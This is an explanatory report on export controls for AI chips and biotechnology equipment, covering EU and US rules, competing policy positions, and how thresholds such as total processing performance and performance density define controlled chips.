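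The member states accepted another set of commitments on 15 April 2026. Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, in force since 20 November 2026, extends the series to more data-centre chips and to equipment for cleaning silicon wafers and for inspecting the masks that carry circuit patterns. It also covers some items that have little to do with computing, such as equipment for making silicon carbide fibres. The National Law Review notes that the regulation also removes know-how for building quantum computers from the general entry for computer technology, although the machines and the know-how for several of their components remain controlled.

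The series may also apply outside the EU. Norway copies Annex I into its own rules and, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation*, is expected to adopt the 2026 additions too.

National officials were involved well before the Commission adopted the 2026 list. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records the draft as a working document for Council meetings in January and April. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts was due to renew automatically in September 2026 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected at least three months earlier. The Commission had to give both bodies a report on its use of the power by December 2025, but its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, after the deadline for objections.

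### Brussels or the capitals

The best-known case of a government acting alone is the Dutch control on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the leading maker of the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet light. The Dutch government had already withheld a licence to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. On 1 September 2023, after talks with the United States, it also began requiring licences for the more capable deep ultraviolet machines. This national measure formally applied to every destination outside the EU.

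In January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship deep ultraviolet machines to China. That September the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to two older models, which until then had needed American licences for some Chinese customers.

The argument for leaving such decisions to national governments is that they are responsible for their own security and have the intelligence about particular buyers. The Netherlands also knew the technology well and could act while Wassenaar was deadlocked. But its control worked largely because no other member state had a company that could sell the same machine. When several member states have manufacturers of a product, a control in one of them mostly shifts purchases to the others.

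Bargaining power is another argument for making licensing decisions at EU level. The Netherlands had to deal with the United States, and with the risk of Chinese retaliation, over a company that matters to the whole European chip industry. A common decision would have spread that pressure across 27 governments. It would also have required all of them to agree, including those with no chip industry to protect and those with more to lose in China.

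The 500 series moves some decisions about what to control to EU level. The 2025 additions included lithography equipment, so the same entry now covers it in every member state. But the Dutch authorities still decide whether ASML gets a licence. Another government that believes a sale threatens its essential security interests can ask them to refuse. They must then consult that government, but they can still grant the licence. The Commission's recommendation on coordinating national lists relies on governments sharing information voluntarily. None of the White Paper's four main proposals would have given the Commission the power to grant or refuse a licence.

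This compromise is reasonable for items that only one or two states produce. It is weaker for widely made equipment, because governments can apply the same entry quite differently.

### The evaluation of the regulation

The regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it between 10 September 2026 and 10 September 2028. The White Paper had asked for an early evaluation, but the Commission announced the launch in *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) only on 25 June 2026, less than three months before that period began.

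The European Commission's evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation covers unnecessary burdens on trade, fair competition between exporters in different member states, and effects on innovation and international research, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*. The consultation for specialists closed on 11 September 2026 and the public one on 15 October. The Commission has until September 2028 to complete the evaluation. The Parliament and the Council would then need to pass new legislation to change who issues licences.

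## Four views on controlling general-purpose technology

American and European officials could license AI processors much as they license fermenters. People disagree about whether they should, including within the US government. In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. In November it restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. The Treasury secretary had complained that the Commerce Department acted too slowly against one Nvidia customer. President Trump said he understood "both sides of it", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

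Some people want to deny China the scarce inputs to advanced computing, while others would sell them to China under conditions. Many universities and open-source developers want few controls and think all the main suppliers should agree on them. Many governments subject to the controls see them as a way to hold their countries back.

### Deny the scarce inputs

Officials usually treat an item's many civilian uses as a reason not to control it. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan came close to arguing the opposite, that advanced chips are worth controlling because they are useful for so many things. He suggested that about 80% of America's success would depend on 20% of technologies. He included computing among them because it leads to discoveries in virtually every scientific field and drives military modernisation.

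The argument also depends on a small number of suppliers. Electricity is useful for many things too, but nobody could withhold it from China. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China could build state-of-the-art chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the necessary machines. If the three refused, China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies, which could then cut off particular users who misused them. Khan and Flynn thus wanted to deny China the machines but not all of the chips, a milder policy than many in Congress now support.

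Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, added an argument about timing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected AI systems smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to take millions of chips to build, and thought companies might build them by 2026 or 2027. A country that couldn't get that many chips would fall behind, at least for a while. But AI systems may eventually help design better AI systems, so the leading country could make its lead last.

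Even a short delay could matter a great deal if Amodei is right that progress compounds in this way, but if he is wrong, the other side eventually catches up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since it competes with Chinese AI developers. Amodei still held this position in December 2026, when he opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

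Some members of both parties in Congress support strict controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Nvidia's chief executive of raising profits by putting national security at risk, and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

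A control meant to slow down a whole country has to cover every large source of supply, so its supporters keep proposing new restrictions. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, argued that China could avoid limits on physical exports by using American technology "through the cloud". The House passed his bill to extend the controls to remote access. As ETV Bharat reported, senators have proposed that Congress review licences for advanced chips, that the Commerce Department track where chips go, and that the United States compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match its restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

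Supporters of controls would still let some buyers have chips. In January 2025 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, defended the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. She said it would protect the most advanced technology while sharing the benefits with partner countries. The rule exempted certain allies and small orders, such as those from universities, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

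Amodei wrote that he did not want to deny civilians in China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only to prevent their government from gaining military dominance. But a ban on chips can't separate civilian from military uses. Sullivan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so civilian breakthroughs go straight into its national security work. This is a reason to restrict civilian sales as well, but it also means the policy will probably hold back some hospitals and universities, even if its supporters would rather it didn't.

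In the 2022 speech, Sullivan discussed biology under investment, not export controls. He cited an executive order meant to ensure that Americans manufacture new medicines and materials at home as well as design them. In *Foreign Affairs* he warned that China was trying to do in biotechnology what it had done in energy storage, where it has about three-quarters of the world's capacity for making battery cells. The fear here is that the United States will depend on Chinese suppliers, and refusing to sell to China does little to prevent that.

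The Special Competitive Studies Project, the American think tank that hosted Sullivan's speech, also treats biotechnology as a general-purpose technology and has urged the United States to start planning for competition over it between 2025 and 2030. A country can compete without restricting anyone's access to tools such as DNA synthesizers. Anthropic is concerned instead that AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and it has responded mainly with safeguards on its own models.

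### Sell under conditions

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the best-known opponent of strict chip controls. In prepared remarks to Congress in December 2026, he said that restricting American suppliers could give companies such as Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, "a protected home market" that they could use to grow, develop competing standards and expand Chinese influence abroad. Huang compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead, according to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*.

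The argument depends on the fact that developers write and tune their software for a particular kind of chip. Many learn to do so with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and once a company has built its systems on CUDA, switching to another supplier is expensive. If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to adapt their software to Huawei's despite the expense. Companies in other countries may then find Huawei's chips easier to use as well. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar case in July 2025, saying it was better to let Nvidia compete in China with a less capable chip than to hand Huawei the entire market.

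Another argument is that export controls could leave American chip companies with less money for research. *How Restrictions to Trade with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020), by Varas and Varadarajan of Boston Consulting Group, describes a cycle in which these companies use their large sales to pay for research, which gives them better products and more sales. It argues that losing the Chinese market would reverse this cycle. This is a real concern because the industry's research costs are so high, but how serious it is depends on whether other customers would buy the same chips.

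In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, but that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He had also told House committees that not every sale should be permitted and that there must be "boundaries" (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026).

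BIS took a similar position when it changed its policy on the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists three things that an applicant must show:

- the sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers;
- the Chinese buyer has adopted compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers;
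- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product's performance and security.

Under Secretary Kessler said that sales on these terms would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 could slow China's efforts to make its own chips, while withholding the newer Blackwell generation would keep the United States ahead. This is close to the lead of only a couple of generations that Sullivan had rejected.

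Under this policy, a chip has to be good enough for Chinese developers to prefer it to Huawei's, but a chip that good is also useful to the Chinese army and to Chinese rivals of American AI companies. A weaker chip would be safer, but it would give developers less reason to stay with Nvidia. Some level of performance may satisfy both aims, but it would change whenever Huawei's chips improved.

The Chinese government could also protect Huawei's market even if the United States allowed chip sales. Tom's Hardware described reports that Chinese regulators were considering limits on H200 imports and might require buyers to show that they were also investing in Chinese chips. In that case, permission to sell would not be enough to keep Chinese developers on American platforms.

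Nvidia's argument is stronger for countries other than China. In January 2025, the company said the AI Diffusion Rule would "do nothing to enhance US security" and would waste America's technological advantage. A buyer in a friendly country that can't get an American chip may well buy a Chinese one, and the United States then loses the sale and some influence over how the buyer uses the technology.

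Huang has much to gain from sales to China, and his position has weakened. He resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned on 23 November after Trump intervened, according to TheWrap's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Faces Congress, Denies Company Violated Export Laws*. Lawmakers have since questioned him about a customer in Singapore that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with the law and did not knowingly divert chips. Moolenaar said Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit". That may lose him votes in Congress, but it does not affect whether he is right about Huawei.

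These arguments don't carry over well to biology. A laboratory that buys an American fermenter can later switch to a German one without redoing years of work, so selling the machine gives the United States much less lasting influence. Conditions on a sale can still be useful in biology, but mainly for checking what the buyer is doing.

### Control little and jointly

Many scientists have long argued that governments should control only what has a clear connection to weapons. An influential version came from a panel of the National Academy of Sciences in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), at a time when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

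- it is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short;
- it has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source of information about it, or the other friendly sources protect it equally well.

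The panel reasoned that openness also contributes to security. Scientists find errors and make progress faster when they can read each other's work, and a country that publishes freely attracts good researchers from abroad. The panel thought the United States would usually gain more from staying ahead through openness than from trying to keep secrets.

A later committee of the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, went further in *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009), arguing that controls designed for the Cold War were harming American security as well as the economy. The United States no longer led in every field, so rules that kept foreigners out also cut Americans off from important work abroad. The committee wanted items to drop off the control lists unless officials could justify keeping them. Normally, a listed item stays listed until someone makes the case for removing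 it.

University associations took a similar position when, in 2018, BIS asked for comments on its 14 broad categories of emerging technology. They urged BIS to define any new controls narrowly and to keep the fundamental research exclusion, which leaves research intended for open publication outside the EAR.

Countries should control exports jointly because a buyer that one country refuses can otherwise go to a supplier in another. The disadvantage is that one reluctant government can hold up a new control, as Russia has reportedly done in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

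This approach might still allow controls on advanced AI chips. The 1982 panel wrote its conditions for university research, but they are a useful test of the general idea. Chips could meet three of the four conditions because they change quickly, involve difficult production techniques and come from a few mostly friendly countries. It is less clear that a particular sale would meet the remaining condition, which is that the buyer would gain a significant military benefit in the near term. The case for openness is much stronger for a research paper, which thousands of people in many countries could have written.

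The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), organised by Mozilla, argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that closing American models would deny them to small companies and universities but not to a determined adversary, which could steal them. His argument is weaker for groups that lack the skills to steal a model but could easily download an open one.

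Huang agrees with the open-source advocates on this point. He told senators that open models help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety. According to unnamed sources in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*, Trump and Vice-President JD Vance intervened on his behalf partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in openness, because it sells the chips that people use to run these models.

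In biology, people who favour openness generally accept more oversight of the research itself. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), another National Research Council report, identified seven types of experiment that should be reviewed before they begin, such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective. But it recommended that scientists and their institutions do much of the reviewing, and it left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. Controls on equipment with a recognised connection to biological weapons, such as the Australia Group's, fit this view much better than a ban on selling chips to an entire country.

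### Containment and the right to technology

China's government regards the American chip controls as an attempt to stop China's development. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS issued its rule on remote access, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. He called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

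"Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying one country's laws to conduct in another. The new rule affects companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and a data centre in Malaysia may need an American licence because of its Chinese customers. China's Commerce Ministry objected that the rule interferes in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, goes against an understanding between the two presidents and would disrupt chip supply chains, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

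The ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks. It had some reason to expect that the US would listen, since Xi and Trump were about to meet in Shenzhen and their officials were preparing a first dialogue on AI safety. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted that the chip dispute might affect that dialogue too.

Chen Hong, an academic at East China Normal University, described American policy as "technological containment" in the state-run Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. He blamed the new rule on domestic political pressure and rivalry between US departments. Sullivan's own words are also evidence of American aims, since he had openly called for the largest possible lead. A Chinese company that makes medical software could reasonably conclude that the policy is meant to hold back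 China's computing industry as a whole, whatever the company does with the chips.

China's objection to long-arm jurisdiction is less convincing, because China has tried to exercise it too. Both China and the United States seem to object to the practice mainly when the other does it. The rare earth controls that China announced in October 2025, and later suspended in its truce with the United States, would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made products containing only small amounts of Chinese material.

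In biology, the complaint comes from many developing countries as well as China, and it has a stronger legal basis. The Biological Weapons Convention promises its members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 mostly developing member states, has long argued that export controls by a smaller group of countries break this promise. Vaccine plants, for example, need fermenters, and it is mostly richer countries with plenty of their own that decide who may buy them freely.

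In December 2021, the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution *Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security*. The resolution expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exporting materials, equipment and technology to developing countries for peaceful purposes. Most Western governments voted against it. They argue that the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and that they meet this obligation by licensing exports.

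A country's opinion of supplier groups can change when it joins one. India used to criticise the groups as discriminatory, then joined one of them, the Australia Group. This suggests that some of the resentment comes from being excluded from making the rules, and that wider membership could reduce it, though it doesn't show that the original complaint was wrong.

### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to three points:

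- whether officials can define the dangerous item;
- whether denial works;
- what controls cost research and trade.

The four views differ on how to define what should be controlled. Those who want to slow China's computing industry as a whole only need a threshold that catches the most powerful chips, and it doesn't matter much if those chips also have civilian uses. Those who want to sell under conditions need a more precise threshold to separate chips that are safe to sell from chips that are not. Advocates of narrow controls want a link to a weapon, which a measure of computing speed can't establish. China objects that "national security" has come to cover so much that no technical threshold would make the policy fair.

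Whether denial works also depends on what it is supposed to do. If a rival needs millions of chips, a control can let thousands through and still slow it down. A biological weapons programme might need only one fermenter, so a single failure of the controls could be enough to supply it. Supporters of chip controls must also show that the lead gained will last, or at least that a temporary lead matters. Nvidia must show that the controls make Huawei stronger than it would otherwise have become, which is hard because the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry anyway.

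People disagree about how much harm export controls do and whose losses should count. Nvidia counts lost sales and the research those sales would have funded. Universities are more concerned about being unable to work with some colleagues or share some results. For China and many developing countries, the main loss is access to civilian technology. American officials may regret some of that loss, but when a control is meant to keep a rival's computing industry behind, part of the loss is intended.

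## Defining a controlled AI chip

The United States and the European Union define a controlled AI chip mainly by how much arithmetic it can do per second, which anyone with the manufacturer's data sheet can check. But this measure doesn't reflect the chip's purpose, and manufacturers can design chips that fall just below the limit, as Nvidia has done several times.

### Computer controls in the 1990s

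American officials had a similar problem with computers in the 1990s. They rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, in about 50 countries, including China and Russia.

Ordinary computers soon reached the limits. In 1999 the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under the controls, so Apple advertised it surrounded by tanks. Officials repeatedly raised the limits, and by January 2002 the main threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 limit for civilian buyers. Buyers could also link several machines below the limit into a cluster well above it.

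In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, a measure based on trillions of calculations per second, and set the limit at 0.75. The limit had risen to 70 by the time BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The measure counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which engineers need for accurate physical simulations. AI software tolerates rounding and mostly uses numbers of 16 or 8 bits. BIS needed another measure for AI because this one put a single H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies were buying in 2023, below the limit for computers, even though a few thousand H100s can train an advanced AI model.

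### The reasons for controlling AI chips

BIS gave its reasons for controlling these chips in an earlier rule with the same title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued that October. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to make military decisions faster and more accurate. It also mentioned autonomous military systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and the use of AI to monitor and track citizens.

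A year later BIS put more emphasis on large AI models. It expected them to help with weapons design and with tasks such as recognising targets and guiding missiles.

BIS could have relied on end-use controls instead, but these depend on knowing what an item will be used for. In the 2022 rule, BIS argued, much as Sullivan did, that China's merging of its civilian and military industries makes this harder to tell. BIS was discussing American help for Chinese chip factories, but the argument applies just as well to the chips.

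The reasons BIS gave mostly concern what large numbers of chips can do together. None of them identifies a speed at which a single chip becomes dangerous, so any threshold is partly arbitrary.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers

The 2 is there because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so an exporter can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. BIS gave the example of a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which scores 4,800. A chip that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers scores the same. The highest score counts if a chip has different scores at different bit lengths.

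Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,830. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that half the values in the data are zeros the chip can skip, but BIS doesn't count this shortcut.

The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. According to the National Law Review, the applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type found in modern processors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,830 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

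The H200 uses the same die as the H100 and has the same computing performance, but its memory is larger and faster. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, also uses this die, with most of its computing capacity disabled. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9.

ECCN 3A090, the American entry for advanced chips, has had two bands of processors since the 2023 rule:

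- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92;
- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are outside both bands if their TPP is below 4,800. The table applies these thresholds to four Nvidia data-centre chips, including the A100, the model before the H100.

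| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below both bands |

The H20 would fall into 3A090.b if its TPP were just 32 points higher. Nvidia clearly designed it around the rule.

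### The A800, the H800 and the 2023 rule

Nvidia had done this before. The original 3A090 covered only chips with both a score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect carries data between chips, which matters because developers split the training of a large model among many chips that must constantly exchange results.

The A100 had an interconnect bandwidth of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reduced this to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then made the H800 by reducing the H100's interconnect bandwidth from 900 to 400. Both modified chips exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the originals but had the same computing power.

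BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect condition. It said it had learned that additional chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the originals, so they now needed a licence on that measure alone.

Performance density addresses another workaround, buying a larger number of smaller chips. A chip a quarter the size of an H100, with a TPP of about 3,960 on 204 square millimetres, would be below the 4,800 threshold, but four of them would match an H100. Its density would still be 19.4, so 3A090.a covers it too. A tenth of an H100 would not be covered, since its TPP would be just under the 1,600 minimum. Linking ten such chips is harder and less efficient, which is presumably why BIS accepted that gap.

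The H20 stayed below the density threshold because disabling part of a die lowers its performance without reducing its area. Since the interconnect condition had been removed, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full interconnect bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second. The change that closed one loophole had therefore allowed a chip that was slower than the H800 but had faster connections.

The 2023 rule also affected some consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,280, which is too high for the exclusion for chips outside data centres. BIS created a licence exception for such chips, and for those in 3A090.b, under which exporters to China notify the agency and wait 25 days to learn whether they can ship. Nvidia also released a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

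### Memory and the H20 licence requirement

AI chips need fast memory as well as fast arithmetic. They usually use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. BIS added controls on these stacks in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The entry, 3A090.c, covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* interprets the rule as an attempt to prevent circumvention. Chinese companies designing their own AI processors could otherwise have bought the memory separately.

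The export control on high-bandwidth memory did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 in China with 96 gigabytes of it, although a Chinese competitor needed a licence to import similar memory by itself.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS imposed the requirement by letter and left the published thresholds unchanged, so an exporter could not have learned about it from the control list.

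The policy lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences, and BIS began to issue them in August, under an arrangement to give the government a share of the revenue. The H20's memory was a reasonable technical ground for controlling it, but the chip had not changed, and the decision to license it again was about trade and industrial policy.

### The foundry presumption

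Nvidia can calculate the TPP of a chip it designed, but a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies, may not know enough to do so. Although the foundry sees the circuit pattern, the customer may misdescribe the product or later package several dies together as one processor.

In January 2025 BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The rule requires foundries and the companies that package and test chips to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies to chips made with processes of roughly 16 nanometres or smaller, including many phone and car chips.

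One way to overcome it was to use a chip designer that BIS accepted, either an "approved" designer, which BIS lists by name, or an "authorized" one, which qualifies mainly by where it is headquartered. Another was for a trusted manufacturer or packaging company to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. A packaging company can estimate the transistor count from the die area and manufacturing process, without knowing how fast the chip will run.

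BIS narrowed these options in November 2026. The options remaining for other designers' chips depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so those without "approved" status face immediate disruption.

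The presumption makes it harder to disguise a powerful chip as an ordinary one, but it also bases part of the decision on who designed the chip rather than what it can do. An Israeli company with a harmless car chip may now have more trouble than an American company with the same chip.

### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits cover chips much more powerful than the H20. To qualify, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

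An H200 still needs a licence under 3A090, and the new limits only affect how officials judge the application.

The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS named, has a TPP of about 20,920 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the limits just above these figures. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of roughly 8,000 gigabytes per second.

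Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a company sends the same chip from Taiwan or Singapore to China, or to a Chinese company's data centre in another country. Many of these chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States to qualify for case-by-case review, and they face an import tariff there.

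Besides meeting the conditions on American supply, customer screening and independent testing, the applicant has to certify that:

- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no organisation on the Entity List will get remote access to them;
- it has told BIS which users from China, Russia and certain other countries will rent the chips;
- a company renting out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

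The total TPP of a chip model shipped to China also may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, up to 500,000 could go to China. The calculation starts from the model's first commercial shipments in the United States, so a chip that has sold well for years has a much higher limit than a new one.

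Before each shipment leaves, the laboratory has to check it, including the chips' total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. It can test a sample, but it must choose the sample itself. It must have no financial stake in any party to the sale, and no company based in China or another arms-embargoed country may control it.

The laboratory can establish that a chip is an H200, but no test in the United States can confirm that a Chinese buyer will keep it from the military. For that, BIS has to rely largely on the buyer's procedures and what the buyer tells the exporter.

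The H200 has more than three times the TPP that first triggered a licence requirement in 2022, and nearly seven times that of the H20, which BIS had restricted nine months earlier. Chips had improved in the meantime, but that does not explain such a large change. BIS had moved from holding China below a fixed level of computing power to trying to keep it behind American customers.

### The European thresholds

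The EU list uses the same two measures but has a higher threshold. Since 2025 it has covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The November 2026 version of Annex I adds chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their density is at least 5.92. The National Law Review reports that this new band includes only chips designed for data centres. The list also covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain listed chips.

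The addition brings the European list much closer to 3A090.a. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, was below the European threshold until November, but its density of 6.0 now puts it on the list. The RTX 4090 is on the American list but remains off the European one because it is a gaming card with a TPP below 6,000.

The two lists still differ. A large data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 would be on the American list but not the European one. The EU also has no equivalent of 3A090.b for less powerful chips. The H20 is below the thresholds of both lists.

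The foreign direct product rules often bring such chips under American control anyway, which makes these differences less important. The European thresholds would matter more for a chip designed and made without American technology.

### What peak performance leaves out

The most common technical objection to TPP is that it doesn't account for memory. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read the AI model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, memory bandwidth limits an H100 to reading them all about 48 times per second, an H20 to 57 and an H200 to 69. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce answers faster than an H100, although its TPP is only 15% as high.

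This calculation is simplified. A chip that serves many users at once can share each reading of the weights among them, which makes its arithmetic speed matter more. Arithmetic speed is also the main limit on most of training, where matching the peak performance of one H100 would take nearly seven H20s. TPP is therefore a better measure for controlling the training of models than for controlling their use, but the distinction has become less clear because developers now train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of trial answers.

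TPP also applies to one chip at a time, while the military uses that worry BIS may need thousands. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, though this takes more electricity and equipment. BIS tried to address this in 2022 with a separate end-use control on supercomputers in China, but that control depends on the exporter knowing where the chips will go.

Software also affects the value of a chip. Peak performance is what a chip would achieve if every part of it were busy all the time, which never happens. A chip with poor software may achieve much less of its peak than an Nvidia chip with the same TPP. Good software can also make up for some of a chip's weaknesses. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s with software that let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data, which reduced the effect of the H800's slower interconnect.

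Finally, TPP doesn't account for the gains from using shorter numbers. A chip that can do twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 bits has the same TPP at both lengths. But if a developer can train a model almost as well with 8-bit numbers, the chip becomes nearly twice as useful without getting any closer to the threshold.

BIS could use a more realistic measure by testing how quickly each chip trains or runs a standard AI model. But the result would depend on the model and the software. It would also improve whenever programmers found a better method, so a chip that needed no licence in March might need one in June. Manufacturers could also hold back their best software until after the test.

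Exporters have had difficulty with even the simple measures. One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that only a few experts could understand it. Others pointed out that exporters could calculate a chip's score in more than one way. BIS rejected the first criticism but accepted the second, and defined TPP more precisely. It also replaced a vague reference to other products that met the same thresholds with specific paragraphs in nine other entries. These paragraphs cover equipment such as servers and encryption devices that contain powerful chips.

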